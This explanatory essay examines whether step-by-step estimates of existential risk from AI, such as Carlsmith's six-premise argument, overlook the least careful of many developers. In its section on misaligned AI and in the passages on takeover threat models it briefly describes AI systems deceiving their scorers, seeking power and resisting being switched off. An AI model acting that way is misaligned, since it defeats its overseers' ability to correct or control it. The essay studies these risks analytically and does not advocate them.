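# The "someone will build it anyway" argument against step-by-step estimates of AI risk

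## How do step-by-step estimates of AI risk work?

Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes estimate the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction or an irreversible loss of control. There are no past cases to count, so the estimate has to be based on an argument. They list what would have to happen, judge how likely each part is, and combine these judgments using the rules of probability.

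A conjunctive estimate breaks the outcome into steps that must all happen and multiplies their probabilities, so the result can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step. A disjunctive estimate counts several routes, any one of which is enough, so the result can't be lower than the probability of the most likely route. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, cites Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) as a conjunctive example. Carlsmith wrote that report at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. The entry's disjunctive example is by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Both kinds of estimate are simplifications, since a real disaster might need A and B together, or C alone.

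### "And", "or" and conditional probability

An exercise in OpenStax's *Two Basic Rules of Probability*, from a free statistics textbook, illustrates how these estimates work. Carlos, a football player, scores with 65% of his shots and is about to take two. How likely is he to score with both?

Carlos is a streaky player, and once he has scored, his next shot goes in 90% of the time. That 90% is a conditional probability, which is the probability of a step assuming the earlier steps have happened. The chance that he makes both shots is therefore 65% of 90%, or 58.5%. Using 65% for both shots would give about 42%, which is too low because he is more likely to score when he has just scored.

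To see why multiplying works, imagine 1,000 matches in which he takes two shots. He scores with the first in 650 of them. In 90% of those 650 he scores again, which makes 585 matches out of 1,000. The multiplication takes a fraction of a fraction, and nothing in it requires the two shots to be independent of each other. (Using 65% twice would require that, and this is where the 42% goes wrong.) A third shot would take a further fraction of the 585, and so on for as many steps as anyone likes:

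P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The probability that every step happens is the product of the steps' probabilities, provided each is estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. This is a theorem, so multiplication alone is no reason to object to a step-by-step estimate that meets this condition. People may still be biased when they estimate the individual probabilities.

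To find the chance that one event "or" another happens, we add their chances and subtract the chance that both happen. For Carlos's two shots, adding 65% and 65% gives 130%, which counts every match with two goals twice. Subtracting the 58.5% chance of two goals leaves a 71.5% chance that he scores at least once. If the shots were independent, that chance would be about 88%. His streakiness makes two goals more likely but at least one goal less likely, because his goals bunch together in the same matches and leave more matches with none.

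### Misaligned AI

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, including gaining power over people. A developer is any company, state or group able to build or deploy AI of the dangerous kind. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith compared two bad employees. One gives a poor presentation, which is a failure of competence. The other cleverly steals the company's money, which is like misalignment because the work is competent but serves the wrong end. Misalignment could arise because developers train on a stand-in for what they want. If people score an AI's answers and training rewards high scores, a capable enough system might learn to get them by deceiving the scorers. Money, computing resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned system that plans ahead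 has a reason to seek these forms of power and to resist anyone who would take them away. A crude version of this behaviour has already appeared in a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set for two teams of AIs. The rewards depended only on seeing or staying unseen, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. How far this carries over to much more capable systems is disputed, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a philosophical review of the case for catastrophic risk, presents the power-seeking argument as holding "under certain assumptions".

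### Carlsmith's six premises

Several authors have laid out the case for AI risk in steps. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses five claims. Carlsmith's report has become the standard example because it gives a probability for every premise and explains each one, so readers who disagree can say where.

His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. He considers the period up to 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claims come true.

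| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power once in use than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 21% |
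| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The middle column lists Carlsmith's figures, and the last column shows their running product. His 65% for the fourth premise, a trillion-dollar AI disaster, applies only if the first three premises come true. He gives that about a one-in-five chance, so his overall probability for such a disaster is about 14%.

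The first number comes from his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers with other forecasts to use theirs instead. Anyone who now treats the first premise as certain and keeps his other numbers gets an overall estimate of about 8%. He gives the second premise 80% rather than 100% mostly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful, and collections of specialised systems might do the work instead.

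Carlsmith found the third premise much harder to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. The premise only covers the circumstances a system will actually meet, though, and he is less sure how difficult it would be to prevent power-seeking in those. Ordinary testing should expose many problems before release, and developers have liability and public anger to fear. But a system might pretend to be better behaved than it is, or be so profitable that somebody deploys it despite the doubts.

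The fourth premise is that the damage happens. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots first, meaning visible but limited AI failures that could lead others to change course, and he thinks anyone running such systems has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He still gives the premise 65%, largely because the people involved will vary. He expects the less responsible ones to go ahead and the rest to feel pressure to follow, so his premises do partly account for there being more than one developer. The fifth premise is that the harm grows from a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to six Hurricane Katrinas, to the end of human control. That leaves time for correction, which means noticing misaligned AI and stopping it before the harm is permanent. He gives the sixth premise 95% and admits that he has not thought about it very much.

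In an appendix, he checks his estimate by condensing the six premises into three. He keeps the first at 65%, then gives a 35% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and a 20% chance that deployed systems would go on to cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems, and without such incentives fewer unsafe systems would look worth deploying. These figures imply that he gives the premise about a 15% chance when incentives are not strong. He puts the chance of strong incentives at 80%, and 80% of 40% is 32%, so the other three percentage points must come from the remaining 20% of cases. A table listing only the percentages would not show how much his estimate for this premise depends on the one before it.

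### How firm is the 5 percent?

Carlsmith's estimate is not firm, as he says repeatedly. When he used low-end and then high-end probabilities for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. Multiplying many probabilities turns modest disagreements about each premise into a large disagreement about the result. Six premises at 46% each give about 1%, while six at 86% each give about 40%, and a thoughtful person could assign either probability to most of the premises in the table.

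A smaller change shows the same thing. Adding ten percentage points to each of premises two to five raises them from 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 90%, 50%, 75% and 50%. None of these increases looks like a change of worldview, but together they roughly double the product, from 5.1% to 10.4%.

Carlsmith revised his own estimate by about this much. In a talk in March 2022, he put it above 10%, explaining that he had become more worried about premises two to five in particular but had not settled on new numbers for them. He repeated the figure in a note that May. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written as he was about to join that AI company, Carlsmith (2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's future. That statement has no 2070 deadline and no list of premises, so it is not quite an update of the same quantity.

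Other people have assessed the same six premises and reached very different overall estimates. Some reviewers of the report arrived at 70% or 80%, others at close to zero. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, and Carlsmith (2023) reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The superforecasters gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, which multiply to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure at that point. They gave the last three 25%, 5% and 40%. The group was therefore more worried than Carlsmith about whether developers would face a hard alignment problem, but much less worried about what would follow if they did. Their direct estimate for all six premises together was 1%, while their separate answers multiply to only about 0.2%.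 Some of that gap may come from averaging, since the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' products.

Carlsmith also calls his 5% a lower bound because, even if every number in the table is right, the product covers only the catastrophes in which all six premises hold. He is not claiming that lower estimates, such as the superforecasters', are unreasonable. Outside those premises, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or accidentally deploy a system that did not look attractive. AI that lacks one of the three properties might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like these, an adjustment he describes as unprincipled. He leaves out altogether the catastrophes that do not centre on misaligned AI seeking power, such as those in which the wrong people gain too much power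 through AI.

Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, suspects that breaking the risk into steps like these lowers everyone's estimates by more than the point or two allowed for. One reason to think so is that many companies and states will eventually be able to build dangerous AI, and a single careless one may be enough to cause a catastrophe, however careful the others are.

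## What does "someone will build it anyway" claim?

Lifland's point often appears in the short form "someone will build it anyway", which leaves out most of what has to be true for it to matter. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Several developers will be able to build dangerous AI.
2. These developers differ in how cautious they are.
3. Safe methods cost something, or the developers who have them do not share them.
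4. Nobody stops the least careful developer.
5. One developer's failure is enough for a catastrophe.

If all five are true, the risk depends mostly on the least careful developer, and an estimate based on a typical developer will be too low.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If there were only one developer, nobody else could be careless. If all developers were as cautious as the best of them, none would be especially likely to fail through carelessness, though each could still fail through bad luck. The alignment tax is researchers' term for the extra cost, delay or lost capability of building AI safely. If that tax were zero and the safety methods were public, even a careless company would have little reason to leave them out. A government, a treaty or a stronger rival might stop the careless developer in time. And if others could contain one developer's failure, the result would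 be an accident, perhaps a terrible one, rather than the end of human control.

This objection to conjunctive estimates is itself conjunctive. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 59%, and at 80% each it is 33%. Neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe, since the least careful developer might get lucky and a careful one might fail. But a person can find every premise plausible and still doubt the argument as a whole. Any one of several developers could be the one that fails, which makes the argument look disjunctive, but this matters only if the other conditions also hold.

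### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a blunt version in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He writes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because the chips for training AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. Developers with less and less computing power can therefore gain the same ability. Falling training costs and freely downloadable models also make this easier. He thinks that if all the strongest developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

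For the same reason, he sees little use in building an AI that is safe only because it is weak. He compares it to a sponge, which is also safe but would not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He thinks the first developer to succeed would have to use its AI to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one, and that an AI powerful enough to do this would be deadly if it were misaligned.

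Yudkowsky gives no data for the two years or the five followers, so they are best read as his guesses. The argument still holds if he is somewhat wrong about them. If the gap were ten years, there would still eventually be several developers, but the leader would have more time to make safe methods easy to adopt, and governments would have more time to act.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, writes that he expects alignment to be too hard to finish in the gap between the first team having a sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one. He does not expect it to be harder than every technical problem people have ever faced. If the gap is two years, for example, a problem that takes five years to solve is too hard to finish in time.

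The first team might also deploy its own system early. Soares imagines a team that knows its AI is unsafe but also knows that a state has a copy of the code and is already using it recklessly, so the team decides that deploying is the smaller risk. Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside the comments, called this "pretty imaginable" but disagreed about the window. He expects researchers to have years of work with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem, with increasing help from AI tools. He also expects long delays between developing a system and using it widely, as happened with electricity and self-driving cars. Those delays would come mostly from regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology, so they would not require every developer to be responsible.

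Much of this disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects many alignment problems, such as an AI deliberately behaving well to deceive its programmers, to show up only in systems that are already dangerous. If he is right, the earlier years of work will help less than Carlsmith hopes.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any company or group builds a superintelligence (a machine much smarter than any human) with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This claim is stronger than the five-premise argument, and it relies less on differences among developers, since it hardly matters which one is least careful if all of them would fail. They also make the weaker argument as a fallback. On the book's website, in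 *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent, and thus not a threat?*, they write that even if building a superintelligence safely were remotely possible today, some company would almost unavoidably fumble it.

The book's title is also only a conditional, and "someone will build it anyway" adds the claim that the condition will be met. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, notes that the authors call the title's claim an easy call but don't say the same about whether humanity will build such AI soon. The authors also think people can still prevent it. Their campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, calls for an international treaty, because a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere to carry on until one of them succeeded. They point out that countries have already backed away from enormous nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous biological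 weapons. They therefore think governments could stop the least careful developer, even though no one is in a position to do so now.

### The unilateralist's curse

Honest mistakes can be enough to lead a developer to go ahead, even one who is neither greedy nor reckless, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

In the model, several actors all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain action alone, and its value is the same whoever takes it. Nobody knows that value exactly, so each actor estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The action therefore happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, however low the others are, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winning bidder is often the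 one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who in 1859 had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to his land in Australia. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose five companies are each deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and deploying it would be harmful. Each company estimates the harm with some error, and the true harm equals one standard deviation of that error, which is about the size of a typical mistake. A company will deploy only if its estimate is too optimistic by more than one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens about 16% of the time, so each company has an 84% chance of holding back. If the errors are also independent, the chance that all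 five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. That leaves a 58% chance that at least one company deploys, even though each company has only a 16% chance of doing so.

The table gives the chance that at least one actor goes ahead, for different numbers of actors and different amounts of harm.

| Number of actors | Bad by half a standard deviation | Bad by one | Bad by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
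| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

The curse is strongest when the harm is small compared with the typical error in estimating it. If a system were obviously terrible, five well-meaning companies would probably all see that. Current tests leave a lot of room for error. When it announced a new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't establish that it is high either. Two companies could honestly reach opposite decisions from results like these.

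The curse supports the premise that developers differ in caution, because random error alone will make some of them act less cautiously than others. It does not establish the rest of the argument. The 58% is the chance that someone goes ahead with something harmful, which may be much less severe than a catastrophe. The figure also holds only if developers' errors are independent, and companies that read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes.

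Actors who know about the curse can correct for it by asking, before they go ahead, what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four actors do best if each goes ahead only when it estimates the action's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. For an action that is bad by one standard deviation, this rule cuts the chance that any of the four goes ahead from 50% to 9%. An action that is good by the same amount still happens 94% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw inherent to all agents. But if just one of the four ignores the rule, the chance that somebody takes the harmful action rises from 9% to 21%. The correction therefore works best when everybody makes it, and the developers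 who most need to make it may be the least likely to do so.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted alone have often done the world good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may look this way, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access presumably disapproved. But they suspect that successes are easier to remember than failures. Whoever is right, the objection applies mainly to a general rule against acting alone. The argument about AI concerns one kind of action, and if building dangerous AI is harmful, the good that people have done by acting alone in other cases does not make it safer.

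### How much do developers differ?

For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had independent experts assess nine AI companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The three that failed were xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. So the least careful developers are not all in one country, where one government could deal with them.

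*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety plans of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Each of these practices already appears in at least one company's plan, so secrecy can't be the main reason others lack them. Cost or a lack of interest seems more likely, and either would fit the premise that safety measures burden the developers who adopt them.

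Both comparisons measure policies and practices, which are only a rough guide to how a company would behave with a dangerous system. Assessors also disagree about the order. The 2025 evaluation gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, had given Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Developers clearly differ, but it is much less clear which is the least careful. Even the best scores are low. On the written plans, the gap between the best developer and full marks is more than twice the gap between the worst developer and the best. These scores support the view that the careful developers are also likely to fail, and on that view the differences between companies matter less.

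A careless developer also has to be capable of building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that reckless companies need not be incompetent, because cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing managers played down problems with a flight control system on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in their industries. These examples show that a reckless company can stay near the front, but not how often this happens, because they leave out companies that cut corners and collapsed.

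### Would anyone stop the least careful?

A careful developer could refuse to go further until it knew how to do so safely. In earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the unconditional promise. The company now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

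Its explanation is close to the five-premise argument. The overall risk depends on many developers, and if one paused while the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) repeats the passage almost word for word.

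In its announcement, Anthropic blamed not only competition but also ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could manage alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, considers it currently impossible to secure an AI model against the world's most capable hackers. A company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise would have good reason to mention its competitors, so the explanation is weak evidence that pausing alone would be useless. The decision itself is better evidence, because the company that ranks first in the safety index will no longer promise to stop on its own. According to Axios, the index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. If this continues, developers may differ less in caution because the careful ones have relaxed, which would make the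 argument's premise about differences less true without making anyone safer.

Governments have more power to stop a developer than its competitors do. According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. These rules make carelessness easier to see, but requiring a published plan does not by itself stop a developer from going ahead.

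Voluntary restraint has worked at least once in another field. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. That moratorium had to last less than a year, while a pause in AI might have to last much longer and cover companies and states that distrust each other. The example is therefore a reason to think restraint is possible, but not to expect it.

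### The same words as an excuse

People also say "someone will build it anyway" to justify building dangerous AI themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The risk argument is a forecast about what a group of developers will do, so it takes further premises to justify what one of them ought to do. Staying out would have to change little, or taking part would have to make things safer, for example because the company is more careful than its rivals and influences them. The company's own work must also not speed up its rivals so much that it cancels the benefit.

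Yudkowsky and Soares accept the forecast but reject the justification. They write that if a company really believes its competitors force it to continue, it should be begging world leaders to end the race. The justification can also help make the forecast true. If five companies each build dangerous AI only because they expect the other four to, all five build it, although each would have preferred that nobody did.

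Anthropic's new policy includes a partial answer to this problem. The company promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show that their risks are contained, it promises to match their protections, and to delay development until it can. Promises like these could help companies that would all rather be careful, provided they can verify what the others are doing. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold.

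The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a mistaken belief of this kind. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

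## Do published estimates leave out all but one developer?

Suppose three companies can build dangerous AI and two of them align theirs, meaning that their systems pursue the goals the companies intended. A phrase like "we solve alignment" could mean that at least one developer has aligned its AI, which is true here, or that every developer has, which is false. If the third company's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, only alignment by every developer would prevent it.

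The two readings are easy to confuse. Someone estimating the chance that researchers will solve alignment will probably picture a team finding a method, testing it and publishing it. But the method must also arrive before the dangerous systems do, and each developer must hear of it, pay for it and apply it correctly. The chance that all developers do this is no higher than the chance that a particular company does, which is no higher than the chance that at least one does. An estimator who pictures a single success will therefore tend to put the risk too low.

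Every developer whose failure to align its AI could become a global catastrophe has to succeed. Saying "every developer" without that condition is a little too strong, since it would include a hobbyist with a small model and a company whose AI others could easily contain.

The charge against published estimates is that they use numbers for one developer instead of numbers for all developers. Three estimates give enough detail to check this.

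### Carlsmith's "some"

Carlsmith's premises, as worded, are not limited to one developer. His fourth premise is that "some" deployed systems seek power and collectively cause over $1 trillion of damage, and his fifth is that this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until humanity has lost control. One careless developer's systems could make both premises true, and so could many small failures by different developers. Carlsmith points out that a single decision to deploy may add very little risk, while many such decisions add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused.

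He also expects, in section 5.3.2 of his report, that once some developers can build these systems, more and more will become able to unless somebody actively prevents it. Without a lot of coordination, they will differ in what they believe, value and stand to gain. Some may be overconfident about their own systems, and others may care more about profit than about harm to society. In a footnote he suggests an analogy with the winner's curse, the auction problem that resembles the unilateralist's curse.

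Carlsmith says that more developers make a failure more likely only to the extent that safety takes some caution and responsibility. Alignment might turn out to be easy for everybody, in which case more developers would add little risk. He adds that if caution is slow, developers who spend less on alignment may improve their systems faster, and the others must either cut back too or let the least careful developers end up with the most powerful systems. But he notes that responsible developers often have more money and talent, and that drug companies race to be first without an obvious collapse in safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability stop them from cutting too many corners.

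So he did consider the other developers, but he may have given them too little weight when he chose his numbers. In an appendix, he restates the argument as a list of things going right and gives the fourth item a 35% chance. Since the trillion dollars is a collective total, this is the chance that all the world's developers together stay below it until 2070, even though safe systems are much harder to build and the incentives to build some version are strong. Someone who expects a dozen capable developers by then may find 35% rather high.

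Carlsmith's 35% reflects warning shots, the incentive to avoid such a damaging mistake, and the chance that the systems will be too limited to do so much harm. The incentive is weakest for the least careful developer. Warning shots could restrain every developer if a visible accident led governments to act, but Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination and compares it to climate change. None of this shows that 35% is wrong, but it is the number a critic should argue about.

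His third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, may leave another gap. He gives this premise 40%. The other 60%, where the first two premises hold but safe systems are not much harder to build, makes up about 31% of the total probability, and his product includes no catastrophes from those cases. But there could still be some alignment tax in them, and a company in a hurry might skip a safety step that takes only a month. The percentage point or two that he adds for catastrophes outside his premises could cover this, although his examples don't mention it. The extra risk may well be small, since most developers would have safe systems and could help to contain the one that didn't.

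### Did he think nobody might try?

Whether an estimate leaves out all but one developer can depend on what a premise means. In 2025, in the comments on the post *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky attacked Carlsmith's 5% estimate for including "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI", meaning AI that makes and carries out plans. If the second premise did mean this, it would be a clear case of leaving out all but one developer. An 80% chance of trying might be reasonable for one company, but the chance that nobody in the world tries is close to zero.

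Another commenter replied that this misdescribed the report, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The premise is that there will be strong incentives to build systems with all three of Carlsmith's properties, a narrower category than agentic AI. Carlsmith explains "incentives" with an example. If people want tables and manufacturers can only make flammable ones, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones.

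His remaining 20% is mostly doubt about how useful planning and strategic awareness will be. Their usefulness is a fact about the technology, so it would be the same for every developer. Adding ten more companies would do little to change the 20%, though one of them might build such a system anyway out of curiosity.

Commenters in the same thread also discussed whether 80% was too low. The one who had corrected Yudkowsky put the premise at about 90%. Someone replied that spending of more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive, said that people were clearly trying to build such systems already, and offered a bet. The first commenter had a larger sum in mind but agreed that people would already pay over $50 billion for a strong system of this kind, and settled on 90% to 95%. The remaining doubt came mainly from the chance that a different design will be more competitive by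 the time such systems are possible. This commenter also thought Carlsmith's estimate was badly wrong for other reasons, including that AI could take over even without these incentives.

Carlsmith's 80% looks low now, but raising it to 100% and keeping his other numbers would increase their product only from 5.1% to 6.4%. If the 80% was a mistake, it was a mistake about how useful a kind of AI would be.

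### Bentham's Bulldog's five ways out

The charge is stronger against an estimate by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, he lists five ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Harms quotes the list in a long reply. The last column of the table multiplies the chances that each way out fails.

| Way out | Chance that it works, if those above it fail | Chance that none has worked so far |
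|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People notice a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger calls 2.6% an insanely high chance of human control ending and encourages readers to work on alignment. The figure leaves out people deliberately misusing AI, for which he estimates a further 8%.

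Harms objects to the 70% for better alignment methods. He argues that such methods are a way out only if researchers find them fast enough and developers then use them "in every AI that matters". If there is any alignment tax, competition might stop developers from ever adopting them.

The blogger had agreed to part of this in conversation, when he accepted Harms's paraphrase of the five stages as accurate. In that paraphrase, the creators of the dangerous AIs "will choose to use these methods". His estimate therefore nominally accounts for whether developers adopt the methods, but it is unclear whether he lowered the 70% to allow for it.

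The reasons Harms quotes from the review suggest that the blogger didn't account for other developers. Researchers can run an AI through the same situation many times, read its written reasoning, set traps in which it thinks it is acting in the real world, and perhaps build a lie detector. AI may also help with the research. These are reasons to expect somebody to find good methods, but not to expect a company that is behind in the race to use them. The blogger defends multiplying his probabilities by saying that he explicitly assumes the earlier ways out have failed. That answers a different complaint, since a probability can be properly conditional and still describe only one developer.

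The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose there is still a 70% chance that researchers find good methods in time, but only a 50% chance that every developer that matters then uses them. This way out now works 35% of the time and fails 65% of the time, where before it failed 30% of the time. The product becomes

90% × 30% × 65% × 40% × 80% = 5.6%

which is a little more than twice the original 2.6%. The 50% is only an illustration, but someone would need to put universal adoption close to 100% for the blogger's number to survive unchanged.

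Keeping the last two numbers fixed probably exaggerates the change. In the cases that the new calculation adds, good methods exist and some developers use them, so the world has safe AI to help detect and stop unsafe AI. If the chance of a successful shutdown in those cases were 80% instead of 60%, the total would be 4.1%. On the other hand, the paraphrase of that stage includes a worldwide ban, and the developer who refused to use the good methods is also the most likely to ignore a ban.

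Ordinary training has the same problem. The accepted wording there is that "the large majority" of the powerful AIs, rather than every one, will end up aligned, so that they pose no existential threat. Harms answers that even if nearly all of them are aligned, a single one that isn't might hold humanity hostage with a weapon able to kill everyone. If that is possible, a large majority isn't enough. Cutting this 70% to 35% as well would bring the product to about 12%, though the same warning about leaving the later numbers unchanged applies.

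Harms also suggests merging the two alignment stages, since many of the same techniques appear in both. Together they give a 91% chance that alignment works one way or the other, assuming somebody builds the AI. The blogger told him that the first stage covers all time up to the very distant future. On the "every developer" reading, then, 91% is the chance that no company or state ever builds a powerful AI whose misalignment leads to catastrophe. That is a high probability, given that most of these developers don't exist yet.

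### The routes in *AI Survival Stories*

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from the ways humanity might survive over a few thousand years, and they describe four. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. In alignment, powerful AI exists but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity. In oversight, some AI has goals that would lead it to destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

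The routes differ in how much they ask of developers.

| Route | What it requires of developers | Could one careless developer spoil it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nothing | No |
| Cultural plateau | Every developer obeys the ban, or somebody makes it obey | Yes |
| Alignment | Every AI powerful enough to destroy humanity lacks goals that lead it to do so | Yes |
| Oversight | Every developer controls its own AI, or somebody can control everyone's | Yes, unless somebody else can step in |

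A technical plateau would limit careful and careless developers alike, because neither could build what is scientifically impossible. A ban, by contrast, would depend on developers complying. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no single player can stop, and write that a ban would need the whole world's agreement, although each party would gain by continuing. It would also have to last for thousands of years. They consider bans on anything more powerful than today's systems, on machine learning as a whole, and even on programming languages.

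One of their suggestions would make a ban less dependent on each developer's goodwill. Training large models takes specialised chips that are scarce and very hard to make, so governments could restrict what the chips can do or stop production of the most powerful ones. The ban would then rely mainly on chip makers and the governments that supervise them, who are fewer than the developers and easier to watch. A ban in only one region would do much less. Cappelen and colleagues make this point in reply to a suggestion that unrest over lost jobs might lead to a ban, noting that a European ban might have no effect on the United States or China. The countries that carried on would expect faster economic growth, which would give others a reason to abandon any agreement.

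By the three philosophers' definition, an AI can be aligned without being good. One that cares only about obscure mathematics and leaves people alone would qualify. But they argue that one such success wouldn't last. If a company built brilliant AIs that flew off into space and harmed nobody, laboratories would go back to building AIs they could use. Humanity would need every later system to be safe too, whoever built it.

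On oversight, they stress that many separate things must go right, because different AIs will work in different places under different methods of control, and small chances of failure add up over thousands of years. They don't say whether each developer would have to control its own AI. If one well-equipped government could detect and disable anyone's AI, a careless company would matter less, but that government's methods would have to work on systems it hadn't built.

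Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four routes fails, given that the previous ones have failed. If every route has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% the risk is one in ten thousand, and at 10% it is about 66%. Their "alignment fan" gives the four routes 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, which makes the risk about 22%. They don't adopt any of these sets of numbers, but they argue that the risk is at least 5%. Even if there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works when the plateaus fail.

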